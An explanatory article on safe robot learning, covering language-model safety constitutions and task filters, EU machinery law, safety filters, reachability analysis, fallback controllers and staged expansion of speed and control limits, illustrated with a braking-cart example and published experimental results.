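Some limits depend on which objects and people are involved. A joint angle that is harmless when the arm holds a spoon may be dangerous when it holds a knife, because the blade could point at someone's face. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call this kind of safety "semantic" in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. Their examples include not pointing a knife at a person, not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, and not putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

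Engineers can express part of the knife rule geometrically. For example, they could require the blade to point away from anyone within a set distance, such as 1 m, calculated from the arm's reach and stopping distance. But the software must first recognize the knife and the person, and someone must decide whether the rule covers a butter knife and how the robot may hand a knife over. Nobody can list every such rule in advance, so developers increasingly write the rules in ordinary language and have a vision or language model apply them.

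*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large-scale example from Google DeepMind. Over seven months, 53 robots collected about 77,000 trials in four office buildings, with more than 20 robots running at once at the peak. A vision model described what each robot saw, a language model proposed tasks, and a language model was prompted separately to reject unsuitable ones. The rules prohibited the robots from injuring people, touching sharp or electrical objects, lifting anything heavier than a book, or attempting tasks that involve living things or need two arms.

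These rules show that a written limit can still leave a lot to judgement. A book can weigh 200 g or 2 kg, and the robot has to guess an object's weight from a picture.

The filter was also unreliable. In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, Ahn and colleagues judged 31 unsuitable, and the filter rejected only 17 of those. The other 14 were tasks for a person to perform by remote control, and the operators refused them. The rules did help in scenes that the researchers had filled with hazards. Without rules, 9 of 50 proposed tasks were acceptable. When both prompts included the rules, 25 of the 30 tasks that passed the filter were acceptable.

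Ahn and colleagues therefore did not rely on the language model alone. Each robot had to stay inside a fixed area and paused if the force on its joints exceeded a threshold. Anyone could also stop it with a physical button. Staff removed dangerous objects from the rooms. At least one person had to keep all the robots in sight unless the area was fenced off, and each person usually supervised three to five robots. About 95% of the 77,000 trials used scripted movements, and only 936 used RT-2, the fleet's learned policy. The trials therefore provide little evidence of how well the same precautions would contain a policy that explores freely.

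Newer models have also had trouble applying written limits to images. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models a robot's physical limits and a picture, then asked them to point to objects the robot could safely handle. One robot, for example, could lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two. In 164 such tests, models available in September 2025 broke the stated limits 38.6% to 75% of the time. The three largest models were much better at recognizing danger in text, correctly identifying the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. Extra training on such limits reduced violations, and models released since may do better.

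Models can also misjudge timing. Jindal and colleagues asked models to watch videos and name the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were within 0.75 s of the human answers on average. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels more than 35 cm in that time.

A model that reasons about the meaning of an action can keep the robot from picking up a knife while a child is nearby, but it should not replace the limits on force and speed. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a design that layers this kind of reasoning on top of low-level systems such as collision avoidance.

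### Writing rules from images of danger

People who write rules by hand tend to forget unusual situations. Sermanet and colleagues try to cover these situations by generating rules from data other than the robot's own trials.

The process starts with an ordinary photograph from a home or office. A model proposes a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes the change. The model then writes good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, along with rules against the bad ones. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. Software combines the rules into a "constitution" and removes overlaps. It can then revise a rule repeatedly by generating cases in which the rule would give the wrong answer.

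The researchers also turned 2023 injury reports from about 100 US hospitals into safety questions. Several of the constitutions they tested improved the answers to these questions, even though the constitutions came from the images alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched people's 89.7% of the time without a constitution and 94.7% with a short generated one.

The paper's headline result is an "alignment rate" of 84.3%, the share of a model's judgements that matched human labels. The model read or viewed a situation and judged whether an instruction was undesirable, so the rate does not measure how often a robot behaved safely. The 84.3% is the average of two tests. The best constitution scored 87.7% in the normal test and 80.9% in the other, in which the researchers told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution.

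Without a constitution, the same model scored 83.6% in the normal test and 33.6% in the hostile one. Written rules added about 4 percentage points in normal use and 47 when the model's own values were reversed. The second comparison is somewhat unfair because the model without a constitution had no rules to fall back on. Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, only three sentences long, scored 85.1% in the normal test. The best generated constitution has 128 rules and about 300,000 characters, too many for most people to review.

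Even in the normal test, the best constitution led to a wrong judgement about once in eight cases, which is far too often for a rule meant to prevent serious injuries. Some errors allow unsafe actions, and others forbid safe ones. In a live demonstration, the model approved cutting a banana and rejected cutting a hand, but on another occasion it rejected cutting the banana because the banana was "fragile".

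The generated rules are more useful as a checklist of harms. One requires the robot to move slowly and predictably near people. An engineer might otherwise have forgotten that rule, but still has to set the speed limit. Sermanet and colleagues recommend that people review and edit any constitution before using it, and do not intend theirs for uses that require safety guarantees.

### Inferring limits from demonstrations

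People can also show a robot what is acceptable. Constraint inference means trying to work out from these demonstrations which limits the demonstrators were respecting. This is difficult because safe demonstrations show only what is allowed.

Suppose ten people each carry a full cup across the kitchen, and the fastest moves at 0.5 m/s. Any speed limit of 0.5 m/s or more fits these records. To choose between these limits, an algorithm needs an assumption about how people behave. If it assumes that each person picks a speed at random between zero and the limit L, the likelihood of the ten records is proportional to 1/L¹⁰. A limit of 0.5 m/s then fits best, and the records are about six times less likely under a limit of 0.6 m/s. But if the ten people just walked at a comfortable pace, their speeds are almost no evidence of the limit.

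Detours are more informative. If people usually take the shortest permitted route, and someone carries the cup around a laptop instead of straight across the table, some point on the straight route is probably forbidden. The detour does not show which point, or how far from the laptop the forbidden area extends. More demonstrations from other starting points can narrow down the boundary, but it could still lie anywhere between the routes people took and the ones they avoided. An unsafe example, or a person saying "that is too close", would identify a forbidden point, and the boundary would have to lie between that point and the routes people took.

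An engineer can avoid guessing the boundary by keeping the robot close to a path that a person demonstrated. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* does this with a single recorded path for tasks such as plugging in a USB connector. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the nearest point on the relevant stretch of the path, the software normally guides it back to within 5 mm. The demonstrator kept a safe distance from obstacles, so a robot that stays near the path should also avoid them.

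The researchers chose the width of this corridor rather than deriving it from the demonstration. They used the same 2 cm for all six tasks, so the corridor would include an obstacle 1.5 cm from the path. The software also does not always enforce the corridor. It does not intervene if the nearest point lies behind the robot, because it is meant to keep the robot moving forwards. In experiments with a fixed starting position, it switches off all interventions after the first successful trial that needed fewer than ten of them, although success at the task is weak evidence that the robot no longer needs a safety limit.

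### What standards and law require before learning begins

Companies can start from existing standards. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot itself and another for the complete installation. Jindal and colleagues describe the first part as covering broad physical hazards, and ISO/TS 15066 as early guidance on limiting the power and force of robots that work alongside people. The second part of ISO 10218 now includes much of that guidance.

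The standard relies on a risk assessment of the whole application, including the tool, the object and the people nearby. An arm that is safe at a certain speed while holding a sponge may not be safe at the same speed while holding a knife. For a learning robot, the assessment has to cover every movement the limits allow, because nobody knows in advance which ones the policy will produce.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is more explicit about learning. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Some guides still give the original date of 14 January, which was corrected, as the consultancy IBF Solutions shows in its list of revised dates.

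Annex III of the regulation requires the manufacturer to set the limits of a machine's safety functions as part of its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, explicitly including during the learning phase. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within its defined task and movement space. ENPIRE's fixed interface follows much the same principle, since the learning system can change its policy but not its limits.

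According to the European Parliament's summary, six categories of machinery must also undergo third-party assessment, including safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A neural network that decides when to stop the arm would probably belong in this category, but a conventional speed monitor would not, even if the policy it supervises is still learning. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason to keep the most important limits in simple, fixed software.

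It is less clear whether the category includes a network that was trained before sale and no longer changes. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it may, because such a network still behaves in ways that came from training rather than programming. On that reading, most safety components based on machine learning would need the stricter assessment. Intertek sells such assessments, so it has a commercial interest in the broad reading.

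Many published experiments may fall outside these rules. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, which covers the original proposal for the regulation, lists an exemption for machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. A company that lets a robot keep learning in a customer's warehouse could hardly rely on this exemption.

The EU's AI Act was supposed to add further requirements for AI in machinery, but an amendment in May 2026 removed machinery and its AI safety components from the Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems (Ståhl and Romani, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, 2026). The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani worry about the period before those safeguards are in place, and about any narrower definition of a "safety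 component". They give the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognize a person and leaves no record of why. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

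## Building a first safe region and a fallback controller

Once people have defined failure, engineers need a region of states in which the robot can start and a fallback controller that keeps it safe there. Risk-free learning is impossible without both, and engineers have to find them without trial and error on the robot. They can draw on four sources.

| Source | What engineers have to trust | How it can fail |
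|---|---|---|
| Worst-case physics | The true dynamics lie within an assumed range | The range omits a real effect, or is so wide that the robot can hardly move |
| A hand-built controller | It works everywhere in its assigned region | It takes over too late, or meets conditions that nobody designed it for |
| A simulator with a stated error bound | The bound covers the real robot | Someone measured the error under different conditions |
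| Demonstrations and other offline data | The records resemble what the learning robot will do | The robot strays from the recorded states, or the records are too few to be useful |

Each source replaces experiments with an assumption. Brunke and colleagues stress that a safety guarantee can only come from the assumptions in the formal description of the problem.

### The cart's first speed limit

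With 1 m to the wall and the weakest plausible brakes (2 m/s²), the braking cart's first speed limit is √(2 × 2 × 1) = 2 m/s. If the brakes can actually achieve 5 m/s², about 3.2 m/s would have been safe. In that case, uncertainty about the brakes makes the limit about 1.2 m/s lower than necessary on every run until the cart's builders have better data.

This calculation assumes that the brakes act at once. If they act after a delay τ, the cart first travels a distance vτ at full speed, so the condition becomes

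vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ d, which gives v ≤ √(a²τ² + 2ad) − aτ.

With the weakest brakes, a delay of 0.1 s lowers the limit from 2 to 1.81 m/s, a delay of 0.2 s to 1.64 m/s, and a delay of 0.5 s to 1.24 m/s. If the builders overlooked a half-second delay and let the cart drive at 2 m/s, it would hit the wall at full speed just as the brakes began to act. If the cart is still accelerating at 1 m/s² when the software orders it to brake, a 0.2 s delay lowers the limit to 1.46 m/s.

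When the delay is long, shortening it can raise the permitted speed more than strengthening the brakes. With a delay of 0.5 s, braking at 5 m/s² would permit a speed of 1.53 m/s, only 0.3 m/s more than the weakest brakes. Removing the delay would add 0.76 m/s even if the brakes were weak.

If tyre grip limits braking, the deceleration on a flat floor is the friction coefficient times gravity, so a coefficient of 0.2 gives the figure of about 2 m/s². On a floor that slopes 5° down towards the wall, the same tyres give only 1.1 m/s². A cart that enters the last metre at 2 m/s would then hit the wall at about 1.3 m/s, because the calculation left out the slope.

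Engineers can protect against such omissions by widening the range, but each added margin lowers the speed limit further. A 0.2 s delay and a distance sensor that may read 5 cm too long already reduce the limit to 1.59 m/s, before any allowance for slopes.

### Invariant sets and safety filters

The cart needs a speed limit at every distance from the wall. With no delay and the weakest brakes, the safe states form the set C, where v² ≤ 4d. With those brakes, a cart at v² = 4d would stop just as it reached the wall, so in practice its builders would add a small margin. Full braking keeps the cart inside C. As the cart moves forward by a small distance Δ, 4d falls by 4Δ, while v² falls by 2aΔ, which is at least 4Δ because a is at least 2 m/s².

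Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, define two versions of this property. A set is *forward invariant* under a policy if the robot, once inside, stays inside for as long as it follows that policy. It is *control invariant* if every state in it has some allowed action that keeps the next state inside. When the dynamics are uncertain, the definition also has to cover every plausible model. If F is the set of those models, then C is robustly control invariant when

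for every state x in C there is an allowed action u such that f(x, u) is in C for every f in F.

The same u has to work for every model, because nobody knows which model is true when the robot acts. If C also contains no failure states, a robot that starts in C can stay safe indefinitely.

A safety filter uses such a set to check the learning policy's proposals. Given a proposed action u_prop, it applies the action u that solves

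minimize ‖u − u_prop‖², subject to f(x, u) being in C for every f in F.

If the proposal meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it changes the proposal only as much as needed to meet the condition. Because C is invariant, an acceptable action always exists, and the next state is again in C, so the same holds at the next step.

Suppose the cart is 1 m from the wall, moving at 1.5 m/s, with a new action every 0.1 s. Its policy proposes accelerating at 3 m/s². After one step the cart would be moving at 1.8 m/s with 0.835 m left. The filter allows this because 1.8² = 3.24 is less than 4 × 0.835 = 3.34. If the policy proposes the same acceleration again, the cart would reach 2.1 m/s with 0.64 m left, far outside C. The filter instead applies about 85% of full braking, the gentlest braking that keeps a cart with the weakest brakes inside C.

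The sudden change from acceleration to hard braking is unpleasant and may damage the load. A *control barrier function* can make it smoother. This function, b(x), is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. Schoellig and colleagues' condition limits how much b may fall at each step. For the cart, b can be 4d − v². If the filter lets b shrink by at most 40% per step, it cuts the first acceleration from 3 to about 0.3 m/s², well before the cart reaches the boundary.

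### Computing a safe set by reachability

Few robots are simple enough for engineers to find an invariant set on paper. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds one numerically. It starts with the failure states and adds every state from which a worst-case disturbance can force the robot into them, whatever the robot does. All the states it finds within a given time horizon make up the *backward reachable tube*. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) explains that with an unlimited horizon, the states outside the tube form a control invariant set. For the cart, the calculation would start at the wall, soon add a speed of 3 m/s at 10 cm from the wall, and eventually reach the boundary v² = 4d.

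The result is close to the largest safe set that the assumed dynamics allow, so the robot loses little freedom. But computing it can take too much time and memory, because standard methods divide the state space into a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, the cart's two variables need 10,000 points, and six variables need a trillion. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and would need 10²⁸ points. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), grid methods can usually handle only about five or six variables, and even small problems take seconds to minutes.

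Neural networks can replace the grid. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, learned accurate results on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. They also applied their method to a small racing car, using a network with more than 16,000 input values. But a learned boundary is an approximation, and a small error can label a dangerous state as safe. *ConDR* (2026) notes that neural methods recover the exact answer only as their error goes to zero across the whole state space. Its method trains the network to overestimate the unsafe region, so that any remaining errors are more likely to reduce performance than safety. Engineers would still have to check that training succeeded.

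Scaling up does not remove the need to know the dynamics. In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Rai, Meier and Shih (2020) note that engineers often compute safe sets in advance by assuming they know the dynamics perfectly, which can endanger the robot when they do not. They instead start with a conservative set and update it as data arrive.

### A hand-built fallback

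Engineers do not need to compute the whole safe set if they have a controller that works in a small part of it. Often this controller only has to slow the robot down. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) observes that many robots can reach a known invariant set by decelerating. For the cart, that set is every position short of the wall at zero speed. But a drone that cuts its motors falls, and a two-legged robot that freezes mid-step topples over, so their fallback controllers have to make them hover or regain a stable stance.

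Many safety proofs assume that a fallback controller is already available. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, leaves the design of one out of scope. The experiments in *SafeExplorer* show how risky this assumption can be. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, 8.7% of the recovery controller's interventions ended in a fall. That was over 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

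A good fallback can also take over too late. In *SafeExplorer*, the learning policy controls the robot within a certain distance of a normal standing pose, and the recovery controller takes over beyond it. When the researchers fixed this distance at a quarter of its maximum, Ant fell about 4 times during training but learned little. At the maximum, it fell about 25,700 times.

An early takeover is not always safer. A simulated Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, fell about 2,000 times with the takeover distance at a quarter of its maximum and 390 times at half. Its gait may have kept leaving the smaller region and triggering the recovery controller. Engineers therefore have to establish which states their fallback can recover from, and hand control to it while the robot is still in one of them.

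### Plans that end where the fallback works

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that lets a robot leave the small region where its fallback works, as long as it always has a safe way back. Without such a method, the robot would be confined to that region.

Koller and colleagues write the dynamics as h(x, u) + g(x, u), where h is the engineers' approximate physics model and g is its unknown error. The robot learns g with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ. They assume that the true error lies within βσ of μ with high probability, where β sets how cautious the robot is. They also assume that engineers supply a region X_safe and a fallback controller that never violates the constraints once the robot enters that region.

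At each step, the robot plans T actions. It uses the confidence bound to compute a region R₁ that should contain its next state, then R₂ for the state after that, and so on. It accepts the plan only if

- R₁ to R_{T−1} lie entirely within the permitted states,
- every action is within the robot's limits, and
- the last region, R_T, lies entirely within X_safe.

The robot then takes the first action, updates its model and plans again. If it cannot find a new plan, it continues with the old one, which leads into X_safe, and then switches to the fallback. The cart would follow plans such as "drive for 0.1 s, then brake to a standstill", which would work even with the weakest brakes. If the planner failed at the next step, the cart would brake as already planned.

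The robot starts in X_safe, and every action either belongs to a plan that ends there or comes from the fallback. From this, Koller and colleagues prove that the robot satisfies its constraints throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated risk. This is stronger than a separate guarantee for each moment.

A longer plan lets the robot go further outside X_safe, but uncertainty builds up with each step. In a simulation of an upright pendulum, a robot that planned one step ahead soon stopped learning much because it could go only one step outside X_safe. Four steps gave the best results. With five, the final region was often too large to fit inside X_safe, and the robot became too cautious.

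In the main experiment, a simulated cart had to carry an upright pole to a target 40 cm from the end of its rail without dropping the pole or overshooting the end. Koller and colleagues tested each version of the planner in six repetitions of eight episodes, or 48 runs per version. A planner that allowed for uncertainty but had no return plan failed in 42, 5 and 9 of the 48 runs when it planned 5, 10 and 15 steps ahead. With a two-step return plan, it never failed. At 15 steps, the return plan raised the average penalty for distance from the target only from 153 to 163. But at 10 steps the penalty rose from 164 to 661, and at 5 it exceeded 1,000.

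These results support the planning method more than any way of obtaining a first safe region. Koller and colleagues designed the fallback using the simulated system's true dynamics, which engineers with a real robot would not know. They also set β to 2 because the value the theory requires can be too conservative, so the proof does not strictly cover the experiment. Zero failures in 48 runs is also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

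The experiment also used two plans at once, one to do the task and one to return safely, with the same first action. A filter that always picks the safe action closest to the proposed one can get stuck. In Koller and colleagues' example, a system at position 0 can move to −1, stay, or move to 1. Position −1 has the highest reward but is unsafe, and 1 has the next highest. The policy keeps proposing moving to −1, the closest safe action is to stay, and the system remains at 0 forever.

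Later work on robot arms reached mixed conclusions about this problem. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports that filters checking one action at a time often cause long detours or deadlock, and its method corrects whole trajectories instead. But in the *VLSA* (2025) experiments, a filter that made the smallest safe change to each action led to the shortest execution times, because the unfiltered robots kept getting stuck on obstacles.

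Planning saves engineers from computing a large safe set in advance, but the robot must solve an optimization problem at every step. Schoellig and colleagues note that this problem is relatively easy for linear dynamics with simple constraints and much harder for nonlinear dynamics. Koller and colleagues expected careful programming to make their method fast enough to run in real time.

### A simulator with a stated error bound

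A simulator can justify a higher first speed limit than worst-case physics. Suppose the cart's simulator predicts a deceleration of 4 m/s², and its makers can show that the error is at most 1 m/s². The builders can then assume 3 m/s² and raise the speed limit at 1 m from the wall from 2 to about 2.45 m/s. If the error bound is wrong and the brakes achieve only 2 m/s², a cart braking from the new limit hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s.

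Many projects use a simulator without a bound on how far the real robot may depart from the simulated one. *SLAC* (2025) trains a robot in simulation with penalties for large or abrupt actions, collisions and excessive force. This should make the robot's first real movements gentler, but it does not show how large the difference from simulation could be.

*SPiDR* (2025) adds a penalty to the safety cost wherever the simulator may be inaccurate. If a policy keeps this penalized cost below a limit d in simulation, and the penalty covers the simulator's true error, the policy's real cost provably stays below d too. The penalty may make the robot avoid areas that are safe in reality but uncertain in the simulator. The guarantee applies to expected cost, so it does not rule out an occasional severe violation.

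*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) instead calculates how far the real cost could exceed the limit:

real cost ≤ d + L × ε.

In this formula, ε is the average gap between the estimated and true characteristics of the real system, and L is how sharply the cost can change as those characteristics change. If d is 1, L is 10 and ε is 0.05, the cost could reach 1.5, so an engineer could aim for 0.5 in simulation to stay below 1 in reality. However, ε shrinks only with enough data from the real system, so engineers must run some of the trials the bound was meant to make safe before they can get a tight bound.

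*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a bound on the gap between a simulator and a simpler mathematical model. The bound depends on the state and action and holds over the entire state space with a stated probability. The samples come from the simulator, where they are easy to collect in parallel, so engineers need separate evidence that the simulator matches the robot.

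*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) lists sensor noise, contact physics, motor limits and variation between objects as differences that can invalidate a safety claim from simulation. It warns that a policy can succeed on the real robot and still rest on a false safety assumption. For example, an arm may stack plates perfectly even though its simulator underestimates how hard it would hit a hand.

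### Preset constraints for a robot foundation model

Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* that engineers should not rely on a robot to be careful because it copies careful people. Such copying is the usual hope for safety in *robot foundation models*, large neural networks that learn from demonstrations on many robots and tasks and follow written commands, and it makes demonstrations seem the easiest place to start.

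Their first objection is that imitation does not guarantee safety. More data brings the policy closer to the demonstrators' behaviour on average, but the policy can still produce a dangerous action, especially in situations the demonstrations do not cover. They also argue that teaching a constraint by example may take an unreasonable amount of data, even though engineers could write the same constraint as a short formula. Finally, a policy would need unsafe demonstrations to learn to tell safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour, and some of these, such as a person walking into the path of a heavy industrial robot, are too dangerous to record.

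They add a safety layer, ATACOM, after the model. Engineers give it formulas for the constraints and a model of how the robot moves. It then computes

a_safe = a_drift + a_err + B × a_model.

The matrix B changes the model's action so that the robot moves along the boundary of a constraint instead of across it. The drift term compensates for changes that happen without action, and the error term pushes the robot back if a disturbance carries it over the boundary. The layer runs 60 times a second, while the model outputs 15 actions a second, so the layer can correct a movement between the model's actions.

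In the first experiment, a Franka arm had to pick up fruit, balls and other objects and put them in a box. The researchers fine-tuned the foundation model π0 on about 300 remote-controlled demonstrations, all of them safe. They covered parts of the arm with virtual spheres and used cameras to place a virtual box around each obstacle. The constraints kept every sphere outside the virtual boxes and within the workspace, and kept the joints within their limits.

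With the safety layer, every trajectory was safe. Without it, the arm often hit the table in the easiest task and knocked over obstacles in the two harder ones, even when it completed them. The average success rate was similar with and without the layer. Success rose in the easiest task because the gripper lined up better when it did not hit the table. It fell in the hardest task, which had up to three obstacles. Average completion time rose from 23 to 25 seconds with the layer, mostly because the task with a ball near a large cardboard box took 30 seconds instead of 23.

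The second experiment used air hockey, in which an arm must move quickly without hitting the table. Tölle and colleagues trained another foundation model, Octo, on 500 safe demonstrations and tested it over 500 simulated episodes at several points in training. Octo kept violating the constraints without the layer but never violated them with it, and its success rates were similar in both cases. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that in tests on a physical robot, the unfiltered model's violations increased with further training on safe demonstrations.

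In these experiments, a few hundred safe demonstrations did not reliably teach the two models to avoid collisions, though a much larger or more varied dataset might. The researchers also gave the safety layer the position and size of each obstacle, which the models had to infer from images. They drew the boxes around obstacles themselves to make the boxes reliable. The set-up needs several depth cameras, and it has no constraint to protect a glass that the cameras miss.

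Tölle and colleagues acknowledge that engineers cannot list every constraint in advance for an open-ended task. Engineers can write formulas for the constraints they do know, such as joint limits and table height, before the first trial and without training data. Moving obstacles are harder, and later filters such as the one in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) update their constraints continuously while the robot moves.

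### When offline data define the starting region

Offline data can also supply the safe region itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) describes a family of methods that build this region from states from which the robot has already completed its task. The robot can probably succeed from those states again, so it may explore as long as it can get back to one of them. The theoretical guarantees for these methods require known dynamics, which may include random disturbances.

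*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) tested how much data such a method needs. In each of three simulated tasks, a small robot had to reach a goal without touching an obstacle. In two of the tasks it steered around a block, controlling its velocity in one and its acceleration in the other. In the third it passed through a narrow channel. Neural networks learned from images to predict the robot's movement, the safe set, the goal and the constraint violations. The training data included successful runs and deliberate collisions.

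With fewer than 125 demonstrations, the robot never learned to get around the block when it controlled its velocity. The channel task needed at least 50 demonstrations. When the robot controlled its acceleration, no amount of data the researchers tried was enough.

In each failure, a robot with too few demonstrations often missed the goal, and each miss shrank the learned safe set. After 50 updates the set was almost empty, so the robot classified every movement as unsafe and stayed where it was. It was safe but could not do its task, whereas the foundation models in Tölle and colleagues' experiments steered robots into obstacles.

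Quessy and colleagues' solution, *optimistic forgetting*, deletes recent episodes from the training data when the robot has been performing poorly. With this change, 25 demonstrations were enough for the first task and 125 for the task with acceleration control. The method could be risky on a physical robot, because a poor episode may be one in which the robot hit something, and deleting it would remove evidence of where the danger is. The published learning curves show how well the robot reached its goal, so we can't tell from them how many collisions the change causes or prevents. Engineers could reduce the risk by deleting failed attempts only from the data used to define the safe set and keeping every collision in the data used to predict violations.

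The researchers then compared different kinds of data for the first task. Each dataset had 200 demonstrations, half successful and half ending in collisions. One dataset came entirely from a hand-written controller, and another came from a learning program that had practised a variety of behaviours without a specific task. The robot given the controller's demonstrations learned faster at first, but these were all similar, and it struggled to explore further. After 50 episodes of its own, the robot with the more varied data had a larger safe set, although it took longer to reach the goal reliably.

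This suggests building a first safe region from reliable successes and a wide range of other movements, including failures. But the learning program hit the obstacle many times during 4 million simulated practice steps, so on a physical robot this method would require the collisions that a safe start is meant to prevent.

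## Widening the limits in stages as data arrive

The cart's first speed limit protects it even if it has the weakest plausible brakes. If the real brakes are stronger, test stops below that limit will show it, and the builders can raise the limit. They can then test at the new limit, collect better evidence and raise the limit again.

### The cart's second speed limit

If the cart is 1 m from the wall, brakes without delay and might decelerate at only 2 m/s², its speed limit is 2 m/s. Suppose it brakes from that speed and stops after 50 cm, and the builders know their distance measurement is off by at most 7 cm. The true stopping distance is then at most 57 cm, so the deceleration is at least 2²/(2 × 0.57), or about 3.5 m/s². The new limit is √(2 × 3.5 × 1), or about 2.6 m/s.

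This limit covers speeds that the cart has never driven, so it is valid only if the brakes behave the same at 2.6 m/s as at 2 m/s. Suppose they slow the cart at 3.5 m/s² below 2 m/s but overheat above that speed and slow it at only 2.5 m/s². From 2.6 m/s, the cart needs 55 cm to slow to 2 m/s, and it hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s.

A gradual loss of braking would lower the limit much less. If the builders know that deceleration falls by at most 0.5 m/s² for each extra 1 m/s of speed, the limit drops only from 2.65 to 2.62 m/s.

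### The expansion loop

Brogat-Motte and colleagues give a general version of this procedure. Starting from a control θ that engineers know is safe, their algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Run a permitted control many times from the same starting conditions and record where the robot goes.
2. Estimate from these runs how likely the robot is to be in the safe region at a given moment, and how likely it is to be somewhere from which people can reset it.
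3. Extend these estimates to untried controls. A *kernel*, which is a function that measures how similar two controls are, determines how much the results for one control count towards another.
4. Subtract a margin for uncertainty from each estimate, and permit every control that still meets the requirements.
5. Choose the permitted trial with the most uncertain outcome, and return to step 1.

The loop stops when the uncertainty is below a chosen threshold η for every permitted trial.

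The pessimistic estimate in step 4 is a *lower confidence bound*. A trial of control θ that lasts until time T must satisfy

ŝ(θ, t) − β_s σ(θ, t) ≥ 1 − ε at every time t up to T, and

r̂(θ, T) − β_r σ(θ, T) ≥ 1 − ξ.

Here ŝ is the predicted probability that the robot is in the safe region, r̂ is the predicted probability that people can reset it, and σ is the model's uncertainty. The multipliers β_s and β_r set the level of caution, and ε and ξ are the tolerated risks.

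Suppose the required safety level is 0.95, the multiplier is 2, and the model predicts 0.97 for some control. If the uncertainty is 0.005, the bound is 0.97 − 0.01 = 0.96, and the robot may try the control. If the uncertainty is 0.02, the bound is 0.97 − 0.04 = 0.93, and the robot must not try it.

The robot would learn more from the control it is not yet allowed to try. Before it can try that control, it has to test similar ones until the uncertainty falls to 0.01. A control with a predicted safety of 0.99 requires less testing because it is allowed with an uncertainty of up to 0.02. Exploration is therefore fast where safety is high and slows down near the edge of the permitted region, which Brogat-Motte and colleagues describe as a bottleneck.

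The safety condition applies throughout the trial, but the reset condition applies only at the end. A drone that lands on a high shelf is safe, but someone has to retrieve it with a ladder before the next trial. The algorithm needs resets because it compares repeated runs from the same start. For some systems, resets are possible only early on. Operators often can't reset a batch chemical reactor, for example, once irreversible reactions begin.

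The algorithm also tracks how long each control may run. Brogat-Motte and colleagues suggest that a realistic starting set is every control run for zero seconds, which is safe as long as the robot starts in a safe state. The first trials can then be very short, and the algorithm lengthens them as data arrive.

They prove that with high probability every trial the algorithm selects meets both conditions, and that the loop ends after finitely many rounds. For sufficiently smooth dynamics, the bound on the number of rounds grows as 1/η³, and the number of runs needed for each control grows at most as the cube of the number of rounds. Halving η therefore multiplies the bound on rounds by 8 and the runs per control by up to 512. The theorem does not specify its constants, so engineers cannot use it to calculate how many runs they need.

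### What the algorithm learned in simulation

Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated vehicle in a square 20 units wide that contained a patch of strong random disturbance. In each trial the algorithm chose a control, which was a pair of directions. The vehicle moved in the first direction, then in the second, and then steered back towards its starting point. It had to finish within 2.5 units of the centre. The researchers gave the algorithm one safe pair and ran it for 1,000 rounds with tolerated risks of 10%, 30% and 50%, and then with no limit.

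Looser limits let the vehicle try more controls and learn faster. After training without a limit, the model's safety predictions for 1,000 randomly chosen controls had a mean squared error of 0.002. After training with a tolerated risk of 10%, the error was 0.70, which is very large for predictions of a probability.

However, the strict version had never been allowed to try many of these 1,000 controls, and the theorem guarantees accuracy only for permitted controls. Far from its data, this kind of model predicts a safety probability close to zero, so most of its errors were probably underestimates of safety. For three permitted controls, its predicted trajectories closely matched the real ones.

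The experiment is weaker evidence for the safety guarantee. The researchers set the multipliers by rule of thumb, and the simulation also clipped the controls to keep the vehicle inside the square, so the loop was not the only protection.

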